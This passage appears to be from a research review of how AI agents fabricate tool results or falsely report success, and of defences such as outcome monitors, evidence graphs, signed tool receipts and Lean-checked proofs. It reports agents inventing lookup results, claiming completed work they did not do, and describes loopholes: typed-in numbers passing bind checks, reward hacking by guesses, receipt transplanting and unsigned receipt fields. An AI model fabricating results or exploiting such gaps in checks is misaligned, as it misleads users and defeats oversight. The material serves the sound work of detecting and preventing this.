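Not all of these are invented actions. An agent might process a refund correctly, tell the customer so, and fail the task because it missed a second request. Advani's customer-service labels depend on the wording of the closing message and the final state of the database, so they can include honest mistakes like this.

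Language models were poor at spotting false reports of success. Advani scored how well they separated false successes from real ones, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. None of five model judges scored above 0.65 in customer service, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. A simple statistical detector based on word patterns scored 0.83. If reviewers could check only 10% of runs, the detector would direct them to 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs the detector flagged would be false alarms.

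Sethi and colleagues also relied on model judges, as did Singh. Their judges had an easier task, because the tool always failed in those experiments and the judge only had to classify the reply. Still, small human checks are weak protection against such errors.

### Making silent failures visible

One remedy is to detect a suspicious tool result before the agent uses it. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns simple rules from normal runs, for example that a price is always positive or that an order's status is one of a few known words. When a result breaks a rule, the program leaves the result in place and adds a warning that the agent can ignore. The warning includes the broken rule and a list of other tools the agent could use.

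In a benchmark with unsignalled faults, four models completed 35 of 320 runs without the monitor and 90 of 320 with it. Further tests showed that the improvement came from the list of alternative tools. A warning without the list did no better than no warning. As with the failure line, the agent benefited from having something else to do. But Panthi and Abdelfattah measured completed tasks, so their results don't show whether agents that still failed reported the failure honestly.

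The monitor can detect only what its rules describe. It caught about 46% of faults modelled on the incidents Wu documented. With one of the two models tested, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 in which the corruption was inside plausible text. An error page in a news feed is a fault of the second kind.

Kaynar and colleagues tried a different kind of monitor, which used a stronger model to supervise the agent after an error and ordinary code to check whether the values in the final answer appeared in any tool result. It reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It helped much less on incomplete data, where fabrication fell from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half the rows still comes from real tool output.

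### Is fabrication mostly an interface fault?

Small software changes had large effects, which might suggest that fabrication is mostly a fault in the interface. With native function calling, Qwen2.5-14B made most of the tool calls it had been omitting. One added instruction nearly eliminated dishonest replies, and a list of accepted terms ended a failure that affected every model. Sethi and colleagues come close to this view, attributing most of the fabrication they measured to asking a model to infer a failure that isn't stated in its input.

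The same experiments contain evidence against it. In Gurram's harness, GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs, while Gemini-2.0-Flash called one in only 10 of 200. When no tool ran, the models in the table invented a result in 24% to 93% of their answers. A change of model can matter as much as a change of interface. In OpenAI's test with an unavailable search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did.

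Clear error messages don't always prevent fabrication either. Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest replies after a signalled failure, but in tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents fabricated in 6% to 15% of runs with visible errors such as time-outs and denied permissions. The difference may come from the tasks, since an agent that works around an error over several steps has more chances to go wrong. Kaynar and colleagues also counted as fabrication any wrong value that an agent stated as fact. But when they replaced the data with an explicit denial, DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 33% of runs. The agents that falsely reported success to customers did so even though their tools worked.

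Kaynar and colleagues estimated that the type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication between runs and the choice of model explained 3.8%, leaving about 90% unexplained.

It may also be a mistake to divide the blame between the model and the harness. An invented lookup result reaches the user only if the model writes it and the harness lets it through, so fixing either one would prevent this. If changing the harness has a large effect, the harness is a good place to intervene, but the model may still have contributed a lot.

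These experiments also tend to vary the interface much more than the models. Most of the models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may need less help from the harness. A better test would run several current models through the same set of harnesses, with and without stop sequences, native function calling and a failure line. It should include both working and broken tools, so that agents couldn't do well by always reporting failure.

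Developers can change their own harness quickly, but they have little control over the services it calls. Li and colleagues examined the published descriptions of 2,501 public services, which together have 721,320 parameters, the fields that a caller fills in. For about 85% of the parameters, the description contained no rule that software could use to reject a bad value.

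## Evidence graphs that only tools can write to

A harness can save a model's invented 231 next to the real 224 because the model and the tool write to the same record. A designer can avoid this by keeping evidence in a separate store and restricting what can add to it. This store is often an evidence graph, whose nodes are data and claims.

Two evidence graphs that look identical can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on what is allowed to write their evidence nodes. In some systems, the model writes all of them. In others, tools supply the raw material and a model turns it into nodes. In the strictest systems, only the runtime, the part of the harness that runs the tools, can create evidence nodes, and the model can only refer to them.

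### Graphs of thought

Researchers used graphs to organise language models' reasoning before using them for evidence. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (Besta, Memedi and colleagues, 2024) traces how these reasoning structures developed. Chain-of-thought prompting produces a single path of steps. In a tree of thoughts, the model extends a partial solution in several directions, an evaluator (often the model itself) scores each one, and a search algorithm picks which to continue. In a graph of thoughts, a step can also have several parents, so the model can sort two halves of a list separately and then merge them.

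Besta and colleagues define a thought as "a semantic unit of task resolution", which covers any step towards solving the task, and a link as a dependency between thoughts. The definition doesn't require a thought to come from outside the model. Suppose the revenue agent generates "Q2 revenue was 200" and "Q3 revenue was 218", then merges them into "revenue grew 9%". This is a valid graph of thoughts with correct links and arithmetic, even if the agent never ran a lookup.

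In the survey's general scheme, software can add search results or a script's output to the prompt before the model runs. But the scheme uses the same kind of node for a thought copied from a tool and a thought the model made up. This is harmless in puzzles like Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, because anyone can check the solution without evidence, but it's a serious gap when the answer depends on what a table contains.

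### Nodes that a model makes from tool output

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside a coding agent and builds a graph of its session for human reviewers. Ordinary code extracts trace records from the session log without interpreting them, and these records form the bottom of the graph. A second model, the tracer, then groups the records into evidence nodes, such as a command with its output, and into larger phases, such as checking a result. The tracer also adds links labeled, for example, "produces", "checked by" or "supports".

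In one demonstration, an agent analysed hourly air-quality readings. Its first script crashed because an optional software library was missing. A reviewer could start at the final report and follow the links back through the repaired script to the failed run. The program reads the log directly, so it doesn't depend on the working agent to describe its own actions.

A model still generates the "supports" links. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tracer's choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". They treat the graph as an aid to auditing and keep the original records one click away. They demonstrate the program on two sessions but don't measure how often the links are wrong.

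*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system in which model-written nodes have more authority. The system runs machine-learning experiments and writes a paper about them. Its graph has six types of node, linked in a chain from problem to gap, hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim. Model agents write the nodes, and one agent derives the findings from the experiment logs. An inspector then looks for weak nodes, such as a finding that does not match its log. The system regenerates each weak node and everything that depends on it, but returns to an earlier version if the repair creates more weak nodes or breaks a sound chain. It starts writing the paper only when every claim it has kept has a valid chain of evidence.

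Despite this gate, most claims in the finished papers apparently lacked support. The system's Claim Support Rate was 37.85%, compared with 27% for the best competing system running on the same model, though it scored 87.73% for consistency with the experimental data. The evaluation may have been stricter than the inspector, or the writing stage may have added claims that weren't in the graph. In either case, the inspector's approval didn't reliably predict whether a reader would find the claims supported.

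The third example stores facts from scientific papers. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu et al., 2026) tested an agent called ProClaim on 718 claims from expert databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. One example is "CSK directly activates SRC", which is about two proteins. The agent searches for papers, and a small model extracts the relevant facts and labels each one as supporting, refuting or neutral. Software saves the facts and their sources in a file outside the agent's context. The agent reads and changes this file through short programs, so the entries don't get paraphrased or crowded out as the run gets longer.

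The researchers compared ProClaim with a ReAct agent that had the same main model and search tools but kept the papers only in its context. In the published scores, weighted by the number of claims in each database, ProClaim agreed with the experts on about 72.5% of claims and the ReAct agent on 63.5%. Both agents gave wrong verdicts about 15% of the time, so the whole gain corresponds to fewer abstentions. The results varied by subject. On claims about planets outside the solar system, ProClaim abstained less but gave wrong verdicts about 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the ReAct agent. ProClaim also used a separate judge to decide when to stop searching, so the file may not explain the whole difference.

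In Ai and colleagues' design, the papers come from a real search, but a small model reads them and produces the facts and labels. If it misreads an abstract, the error enters the file with a genuine citation.

### Three rules and what follows from them

The strict form of the architecture has three rules:

1. Only the runtime creates data nodes, and it does so only when it loads a source or runs a tool.
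2. Every claim must point to at least one node that already exists, which may be data or an earlier claim.
3. The system assembles its answer only from claims that lead back to raw data.

Any claim in an answer can be traced back through its links. Each link leads to an older node (rule 2), so the path can't loop and must end, and it ends at raw data (rule 3). The runtime created that data when it loaded a source or ran a tool (rule 1), so no answer can rest on an observation that never occurred.

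If the agent skips its lookups and writes "9%, according to the revenue table", it has no node to cite, so the system can't deliver the answer. If the agent makes a genuine request but then writes a fake result of 231, that number stays in the model's text and never enters the store.

The argument shows where the evidence for a claim came from, but not whether that evidence supports the claim or the claim is true, because it covers only the links between nodes and not their contents. An agent can also leave out inconvenient data and give a one-sided answer in which every claim has an unbroken chain to its evidence. The guarantee fails if the model has any other way to write to the store or send text to the user.

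### How VeriGraph builds its graph

VeriGraph, the system that Jin and colleagues built, comes close to the strict form. The agent answers questions about data files by writing Python code, which runs in an interpreter that keeps its variables from one step to the next. The graph grows in four ways:

1. **Tracing.** After each piece of code runs, the runtime compares the variables before and after to find those that are new or changed. It also parses the code to find which variables went into each calculation. The model doesn't have to request any of this.
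2. **Bind.** To make a claim about a value, the model calls a function named "bind" with a sentence that contains a placeholder and a variable to fill it. The runtime inserts the value itself. It rejects a sentence that has no placeholder, and it saves the variable's name and its value at that moment.
3. **Infer.** To draw a conclusion, the model calls "infer" with a list of existing claims, the conclusion and a written justification. The runtime rejects premises that aren't claims and text that is empty, but it doesn't check whether the conclusion follows.
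4. **Submit.** The model names its final claims. The runtime works backwards from them and keeps only the claims and data they depend on. For a short question, the answer is simply the text of one final claim.

Links can run from data to data, from data to a claim, or from a claim to another claim. No link runs from a claim to data, so a conclusion can't later pass as a measurement.

Suppose the user asks how much revenue grew from Q2 to Q3 and whether this beat a target of 10%. A good run would produce this graph:

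| Node | Content | How it enters the graph | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | The revenue table | The runtime loads the file | – |
| q2 | 200 | Tracing | table |
| q3 | 224 | Tracing | table |
| growth | 0.12 | Tracing | q2, q3 |
| target | 0.10 | Tracing | – |
| c1 | Revenue grew 12% from Q2 to Q3 | Bind | growth |
| c2 | The user's target was 10% | Bind | target |
| c3 | Revenue growth beat the target | Infer | c1, c2 |

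A reader who doubts the 12% can follow c1 to the growth variable and rerun the calculation. If the agent also looked up Q1 along the way, that figure is left out of the final graph because no submitted claim depends on it. The runtime stores the links between claims and variables but doesn't store the links between variables separately. Instead, it saves the input files and all the code in order, so a reviewer can rebuild any value.

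The claims also serve as the agent's notes. The software keeps only the five most recent tool results in full in the agent's context, but shows the agent its latest claims at every step. The agent therefore has a practical reason to bind any figure it will use much later.

### Numbers typed into the code

The target node depends on nothing. The model read "10%" in the question and typed 0.10 into its code, and when the code ran, the runtime recorded a new variable. VeriGraph's instructions explicitly allow the model to type in facts that the user provides. But the model could also type "growth = 0.09" without opening the table, because bind checks only that a variable exists, not where its value came from. The instructions forbid typing in numbers that should come from data, but the runtime doesn't enforce this.

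In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, an agent has to decide which of three warehouses to restock, and it begins by typing the entire table of stock, demand and delivery times into its code. The figures are correct and the recommendation is sensible. But if the agent had typed 220 instead of 120 for the first warehouse's stock, the runtime would still have accepted the resulting claims.

In such cases the first rule holds only formally, since the runtime creates the node but the model chooses the value. The caller largely controls what a general code interpreter outputs. A stricter runtime could reject any claim with no path to a loaded file, but this would also block the user's target. A model could still get around it by writing "growth = 0 * q2 + 0.09", which the tracing would record as depending on q2 even though q2 doesn't affect the result.

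Narrower tools close this gap. The lookup tool in the original revenue example accepts only the name of a quarter, so the model cannot enter a figure of its own. However, the agent can then calculate only what some tool already covers.

For long reports, a separate writing model turns the final claims into prose, with instructions to use only those claims. If it adds a sentence that no node in the graph supports, the user may not notice.

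### Training a model to build the graph

A model without special training rarely completes a valid graph. Jin and colleagues therefore had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, solve tasks inside VeriGraph and trained Qwen3-8B on the results, first on single steps and then on complete runs. They followed this with reinforcement learning, using the reward

R = 0.40·R_process + 0.15·R_infer + 0.35·R_outcome

plus penalties for overlong output and for failing to submit an answer, with the total capped at 0.8. R_process is the share of code steps that ran without an error. For R_infer, GPT-4o-mini gives each inference +1 if the premises support it and −1 if they don't (−0.5 in the paper's main text), and the software averages these scores. If the run contains no inferences, R_infer is 0. The same judge marks the final claims from 0 to 3, and R_outcome is that mark divided by 3.

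Applied to the question of how much revenue grew, the formula gives these rewards, if the judge marks only the growth figure in the outcome score:

| Run | Process | Infer | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads both figures, calculates 12% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Types in 12% without opening the table | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Calculates 12%, then infers that growth will continue | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.60 |
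| Types in 9% without opening the table | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

The reward for the third run improves on grading only the final answer, which would ignore the unjustified forecast. But a lucky guess in the second run still earns as much as the real calculation in the first. Jin and colleagues left out a separate reward for grounding because they considered it already enforced by the runtime, but the runtime enforces only that the variable exists. In most training tasks a typed-in guess would be wrong and lose the outcome score, so this loophole may matter little in practice.

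The inference term also has the smallest weight of the three, although the researchers call it the central novelty of their reward. The reward gives more weight to code that runs without errors than to a correct answer.

### VeriGraph's results

The researchers tested VeriGraph-8B on four data-analysis benchmarks, ranging from questions about one table to open-ended research reports. It scored 73.68 overall, compared with 73.22 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 72.01 for GPT-5.4, both running as ReAct agents with a Python tool. This is impressive for a model with 8 billion parameters, though stronger models have since replaced the other two. VeriGraph's narrow lead over Opus depends on one benchmark, DSBench, where tasks often combine several tables and it scored 66.43 to Opus's 53.07. Opus averaged almost four points higher on the other three.

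The difference was larger in grounding rate, the share of an answer's claims that a judge can find support for in the record the system provides. VeriGraph reached 87.61%, while the 11 other tool-using systems ranged from 59.52% to 78.52%. VeriGraph led GPT-5.4, the ReAct agent with the highest grounding rate, by 9.09 points. Jin and colleagues report a margin of 14.04 points over the strongest ReAct agent, but that figure compares VeriGraph with Opus.

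To calculate the rate, a language model splits each answer into small factual claims. Software then searches the system's record for the passages that best match each claim in numbers, words and exact phrases. A second model decides whether those passages are enough to support the claim. For the ReAct agents, the record is the complete transcript, including reasoning, code and tool output. For VeriGraph, it is the set of claims in the final graph.

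This comparison favours VeriGraph, because searching a few tidy sentences is easier than searching a long transcript, and the model wrote those sentences itself. In the revenue example, an answer consisting only of "revenue grew 12% from Q2 to Q3" comes straight from a variable and has no earlier claims behind it, so the judge's evidence must be either nothing or the answer itself. The rate probably measures how easily a reviewer can find the stated basis for a claim, which is useful. But it doesn't measure how often a system fabricates evidence, and a claim bound to a typed-in number could count as grounded.

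The researchers also removed parts of the training and changed the size of the model:

| Version | Overall score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph-8B | 73.68 | 87.61% |
| Without training on single steps | 69.34 | 72.33% |
| Without training on complete runs | 37.78 | 95.01% |
| Without reinforcement learning | 70.42 | 85.29% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 65.35 | 76.46% |
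| VeriGraph-4B | 68.28 | 69.41% |
| VeriGraph-14B | 75.52 | 88.67% |

The version with the best grounding rate was by far the worst at the tasks. It had learned to make well-formed claims but not to combine them into a solution, and the grounding rate counts only the claims a system makes.

Reinforcement learning on final answers alone lowered both scores below those of the model with no reinforcement learning. This fits the argument that rewarding only the answer does not improve the evidence behind it. Jin and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because longer correct runs contain more tokens and so had more influence on training, which encouraged long-winded derivations.

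The 4-billion-parameter model ran with the same functions and runtime checks as the larger ones, but its grounding rate was lower than that of most of the ReAct agents. So the checks alone can't produce a high grounding rate. The model also has to learn which values to bind and how to describe them.

### PEN-STACK and the answer with no numbers

*PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) takes the narrower approach. It describes a set of 22 tools for designing gene insertions, which calculate quantities such as how safe a genomic site is and how many unintended insertions to expect. Each tool returns a result object that holds the value, its provenance, its uncertainty and the conditions under which the tool applies. When a question falls outside those conditions, the tool returns "unknown". The software locks the object after creation, so a later step can't change its provenance or remove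 a warning.

The researchers wrote 40 planning tasks, each requiring six quantities that only a tool could provide, for a total of 240 quantities per model. They tested each model without tools under an ordinary prompt, without tools but with an instruction not to make up values, and with the tools. In the last condition, a program compared every number in the agent's output with the result of calling the tool directly.

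| Model | Invented, ordinary prompt | Invented, with the instruction | Invented, with tools | Quantities resolved by a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 81.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 97.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 27.1% |

The figures in the first column are less shocking given that the ordinary prompt told the models to fill in all six fields. In the second column, one instruction did as well as the tools for two of the three models, which is an obvious objection to the whole approach. Ali and colleagues reply that 0 out of 240 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.58%, and that developers can't know in advance which models will follow the instruction. That is a fair argument that the instruction offers no guarantee. Tools also have a more practical advantage, because they often let a model supply values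 that it would otherwise have to invent or leave out. In this test, though, the tools could return a number for only four of the six quantities, and the last column also counts explicit unknowns.

The audit requires every number in the answer to equal some tool result, so an answer with no numbers passes automatically. An agent could reply that a site "is safe and should express the gene well" without calling a tool and still pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool call on 3 of the 40 tasks, and each of the other models made none on 2. On those tasks, the models answered in prose and passed, as Ali and colleagues note, "with nothing audited".

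Those seven runs out of 120 barely affect the result, but the same logic explains how Qwen2.5-1.5B could get a perfect fabrication score while completing about a quarter of the work. The rule applies only to numbers an agent reports and doesn't require it to report any. A stronger audit would also require the agent to fill every field with either a tool's value or an explicit unknown, and to support words like "safe" with a result.

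Ali and colleagues say that their design guarantees provenance but not validity, and that its protection against tampering is limited. Code that runs in the same process can build a false result from scratch or bypass the lock. The protection also disappears when the software sends a result over the web as ordinary text. They advise developers not to run the library in the same sandbox as an agent that can execute code. VeriGraph's setup is similar to the one they warn against, since the model's code runs in the Python environment that provides bind and infer. For stronger protection, Ali and colleagues plan to add a cryptographic signature that the recipient checks before using a result.

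## Signed receipts and machine-checked proofs

The signature that Ali and colleagues plan to add is a form of attestation, in which a party other than the model certifies that a tool call happened and what it returned. Without signatures, an evidence graph is only as reliable as the program that stores it. Recipients can detect changes to signed evidence even after it leaves that program.

Attestation relies on two standard cryptographic functions. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any data into a short string, and changing even one character of the data gives a completely different string. A signing function combines data with a secret key, so that only someone with the key can produce a valid signature. A language model can write something that looks like a signature, but without the key it has practically no chance of writing a valid one.

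### The fields of a receipt

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes NabaOS, a system whose runtime issues a receipt for every tool call. The runtime makes the call, signs the receipt and stores it. It then passes the tool's output and the receipt's identifier to the model, but not the key. For the lookup of third-quarter revenue, the receipt would look like this:

| Field | Content | Covered by the signature |
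|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code for this call | Yes |
| Tool name | Revenue lookup | Yes |
| Input hash | Hash of the request for Q3 | Yes |
| Output hash | Hash of the tool's raw reply | Yes |
| Result count | 1 | No |
| Facts | Q3 revenue: 224 | No |
| Time | When the call ran | Yes |
| Duration | 150 milliseconds | No |
| Signature | Computed from the covered fields and the key | – |

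Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the published formula leaves out both the count and the facts. Someone could therefore change 224 to 231 in the facts field without invalidating the signature. This is a weakness because NabaOS checks answers against those two fields. Signing the whole receipt would easily fix it.

The prompt tells the model to tag each factual claim in its answer with its kind of source and the receipt it relies on. Basu adapted the categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified sources of knowledge. "Q3 revenue was 224" is a direct observation, so the software compares it with the facts in the receipt. "Revenue grew 12%" is an inference, so the software checks that its premises appear in a receipt. If the agent claims a search found nothing, the result count must be zero. If it cites a website, there must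 be a record that it fetched the site. The software flags anything else as ungrounded.

This lets a valid inference through with a suitable label. But NabaOS doesn't check the reasoning, so "revenue grew 15%" would also pass as an inference from 200 and 224. NabaOS also relies on the model to add the tags. Between 85% and 92% of answers included them, depending on the model, and NabaOS treats an answer without tags as entirely ungrounded.

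### Detection rates and costs

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Basu inserted an error into two thirds of them, with 200 examples of each type of error.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a real result | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
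| An inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but these six rates average 87%, which should equal the overall rate because the groups are the same size. The false alarm rate on correct answers was 4%. Looking up an invented identifier should expose every made-up call, so the system presumably missed 6% of them because it had trouble extracting claims from the text.

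None of the six errors involves a forged signature. A plain list of tool calls that the model can't edit would catch the same errors, so the signature is useful only when someone might tamper with the list or when a receipt goes to another system.

Checking an answer took about 12 milliseconds and required no further model calls. Asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers took 3 to 5 seconds and caught only 45% of the errors. Basu also compares receipts with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced a particular output without rerunning the model. These proofs take minutes per query and don't show whether the output is true, since a model can run exactly as specified and still output a false claim.

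### Who holds the key

NabaOS signs receipts with HMAC, which uses the same key to sign a receipt and to check it, so anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one. This is acceptable when a company is checking its own agent, but it gives little assurance to a customer who doubts the company.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects to any receipt signed by the agent's operator, because an operator with something to hide could rewrite the record before signing it. Figuera's protocol, Sello, has the service that receives the call sign the receipt instead. The service uses a public-key signature, which anyone can check but only the service can create. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log designed to make later changes detectable. If an agent claims to have paid an invoice, the owner can look for the bank's receipt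 without relying on the agent or its operator.

Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time on a laptop, not counting the time to reach a public log. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue these receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A missing receipt is also ambiguous, because the agent may have done nothing, used a service that issues no receipts, or queried a log that returned only some of its entries. A service could also conspire with the operator to sign a false receipt.

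*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a more limited measure from model providers, signatures on a model's tool requests that work across Anthropic's own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The provider can use them to confirm which model made a request and with what arguments, but outsiders can't verify this, and a signed request doesn't show what the tool returned. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a common receipt format with an optional second signature from the caller. It is an independent draft, not an official standard.

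### A valid receipt on the wrong claim

Suppose an agent states that third-quarter revenue was 224 and gives a valid receipt, and someone later attaches that receipt to the claim that profit was 224. The signature is still valid, the log is complete and the cited table cell exists, so checking each part separately would find nothing wrong. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, call this transplanting. A valid receipt can also come from a different run or an older version of the source.

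Their system, EC-Agent, ties four things together:

1. **The claim.** The receipt gives the claim's exact position in the log (the event, the field, and the first and last characters) and a hash of its text. The verifier extracts those characters and compares them with the claim.
2. **The source passage.** The receipt identifies the document and the position of the passage, and includes a quotation and a hash.
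3. **The execution.** A single hash covers every event in order, up to and including the answer.
4. **The state of the source.** The receipt identifies the version the agent saw and whether it had permission to read it.

The system then computes one more hash over all of these:

D_joint = SHA256(label ‖ D_exec ‖ h_c ‖ ρ_c ‖ H_R ‖ H_m)

The symbol ‖ means joining the data end to end, and the label is fixed text that identifies the format. D_exec is the hash of the execution, h_c is the hash of the claim, and ρ_c is the claim's position. H_R covers the source passages, and H_m covers the run's settings and source versions. Moving the receipt to the profit claim changes h_c and ρ_c, so the stored D_joint no longer matches.

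Hu and colleagues made 1,280 substitutions of this kind, and the verifier caught 1,275. When they moved receipts between claims, it caught 99.2%. A system that stored citations separately from an execution log caught 18.0%. Giving both the same run number raised this only to 22.7%. Checking a receipt took about half a millisecond.

These hashes use no secret key, so someone who could replace the entire stored record could also recompute them. Hu and colleagues assume that the software recording the run is honest, and suggest a signed log or special hardware when it might not be.

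The method also detects only changes made after the run. If the agent itself cites the revenue cell for its profit claim, EC-Agent binds the claim to that cell and the receipt is valid. On 384 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages, a rule that accepted every claim with a valid receipt let through 94% of the unsupported claims.

### Checking the reply against the receipts

Receipts don't help a user who reads only the agent's reply. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes software that compares the reply with the receipts before the user sees it. The software works with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services.

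A proxy, a separate program that relays messages between the agent and its tools, signs a receipt for each call. It removes the signing key from the settings it passes to the tool's program, so neither the agent nor the tool should be able to forge a receipt. Each receipt records whether the tool finished normally, reported an error, rejected the request before running, or crashed. Only a receipt for a normal finish can support a claim that something was done.

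After the agent writes its reply, a small language classifier finds claims of completed actions and tries to skip negations, hypotheticals and quotations. Ordinary code then looks for a receipt with the same kind of action and the same target as each claim. If the agent says it deleted "report.txt" but the receipt names another file, the software rejects the reply and asks the agent to try again.

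On a fixed set of 250 replies, this method was right 93.2% of the time. It caught 118 of the 122 unsupported replies and wrongly rejected 13 of the 128 sound ones. Two much larger language models acting as judges were right about 87% of the time. Without the receipts, Epistemic Guard was right 84.8% of the time.

It did less well on 60 new replies from agents with live tools, with an overall accuracy of 76.67%. It caught 25 of 26 unsupported replies but also rejected 13 of 34 sound ones, a false alarm rate of 38.24%. Six of the false alarms involved tools whose names it didn't recognise. The other seven involved sentences like "I attempted the update, but it failed". Maxwell argues that a false alarm only causes a retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt other systems. That trade-off is generally reasonable, but these seven retries penalise agents for honestly reporting a failure, which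 developers want to encourage.

Epistemic Guard also checks only claims about actions that change something, such as sending a message or editing a file. It would probably accept "according to the revenue table, revenue grew 9%", because that sentence isn't about such an action.

### Proofs that start from tool results

Neither NabaOS nor VeriGraph checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For some claims, a proof assistant can do this.

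Lean is a widely used proof assistant, a program in which the user writes a precise statement and a proof of it. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a one-line example that assumes a = b and proves b = a. Lean proofs normally concern mathematics, which needs no outside evidence. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, extends the approach to claims about data with a system called EG-VAR, which has four layers:

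1. **Tools.** The runtime runs a fixed set of queries on a table, such as looking up a cell or adding up a column, and records each result as an attested payload.
2. **Rules for the source.** Each table comes with a list of approved rules, called lifts, that turn facts about its cells into facts about the world.
3. **The kernel.** Lean checks the proof, and the system marks a claim Verified only if the proof passes.
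4. **The solver.** A language model chooses the queries, proposes an answer and writes the proof. The system doesn't trust anything it writes until the kernel has checked it.

The lifts are needed because a tool can report only what a table contains. For example, a query on a table of craters returns 78 as the largest value in the diameter column, in a row whose name cell contains "cleopatra". A lift for this table states that the name column identifies what each row is about. From the query result and the lift, the solver can prove that Cleopatra has the largest diameter. Without a suitable lift, the solver can't prove the claim, and the system abstains.

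The rule mkVerified marks a claim as Verified only if the claim follows, under a fixed interpretation, from an attested payload, which only the runtime can create. Ren calls this rule the only way to create Verified evidence, but in the implementation the runtime can also enter a tool result directly as Verified evidence about the table, and a lift then extends that status to a claim about the world. The final check accepts both routes. Both start with a tool result, so the difference matters mainly to someone auditing the code.

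EG-VAR has four grades of evidence: Verified, Supported, Plausible and Speculative. A proof can lower a grade but never raise it, so a conclusion is no stronger than its weakest premise. If an agent guesses that Q3 revenue was around 220 and labels the guess Speculative, a growth rate calculated from it is also Speculative. Ren's experiments don't test the lower grades, because every run ends in either a Verified answer or an abstention.

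### A worked proof

One of Ren's examples uses a table about tribunals of the Spanish Inquisition. These tribunals sometimes carried out executions "in effigy", on an image of someone who had fled or died.

| Tribunal | Executions in person | Executions in effigy |
|---|---|---|
| Córdoba | 17 | 19 |
| Valencia | 2 | 0 |

The question is how many more executions of both kinds there were in Córdoba than in Valencia. EG-VAR answers it as follows:

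1. The formal goal asks for an answer and four other numbers, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. It requires Verified evidence that each of the four is the correct total for its tribunal and type of execution, and a proof that the answer equals (a₁ + a₂) − (b₁ + b₂).
2. The solver requests four sums, and the runtime returns 17, 19, 2 and 0.
3. The table's lifts turn each column sum into a fact about a tribunal.
4. The solver proposes 34 as the answer and puts the four pieces of evidence in their places.
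5. The kernel checks that each piece fits the goal and that (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34. It accepts the proof, and the system publishes 34 as Verified.

If the solver forgot to subtract Valencia's total and proposed 36, the proof would fail at the arithmetic. If it invented a figure of 21 for Córdoba, it would have no evidence to supply for that figure. When a proof fails, the solver gets Lean's error message and can try again, up to a fixed number of steps.

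### What the theorems leave out

Ren proves two theorems about the system. The first states that if a Verified answer's proof passes a check of everything it assumes, then every observation in the proof comes from a recorded tool run, and every other assumption comes from EG-VAR's fixed library, Lean's standard axioms or the approved lifts for that source. The second states that every accepted reasoning step is valid under those assumptions. Both theorems hold no matter how unreliable the solver is.

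But the kernel cannot check whether a tool ran. The runtime writes each tool result into the proof file as an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. To show that the runtime does this only after a successful call, Ren examines each place in the Python code that writes an axiom. The first theorem therefore depends on ordinary software as well as Lean. An outsider who reruns the proof can confirm that 34 follows from the four figures, but must rely on the log to show that a tool returned them. A signed receipt for each call would help the outsider check this too.

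Anyone who relies on a Verified answer has to trust:

- Lean's kernel and about 1,000 lines of EG-VAR's own Lean code;
- the Python software that runs the tools and builds the proof file;
- the lifts for the table;
- the data in the table.

A wrong lift or a corrupted table can lead to a valid proof of a false claim. The theorems also don't guarantee that the formal goal means the same as the user's question, a problem that affects Lean proofs in general. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which uses Lean for results in engineering, warns that the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements", so people still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

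### EG-VAR's results

Ren tested EG-VAR with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions from TableBench, a public set of questions about tables. For each model, the comparison system used the same tools but answered in ordinary text, without a proof.

| Test | Model | EG-VAR correct | Same model and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables, goal prepared in advance | Sonnet | 120 of 120 | 114 of 120 |
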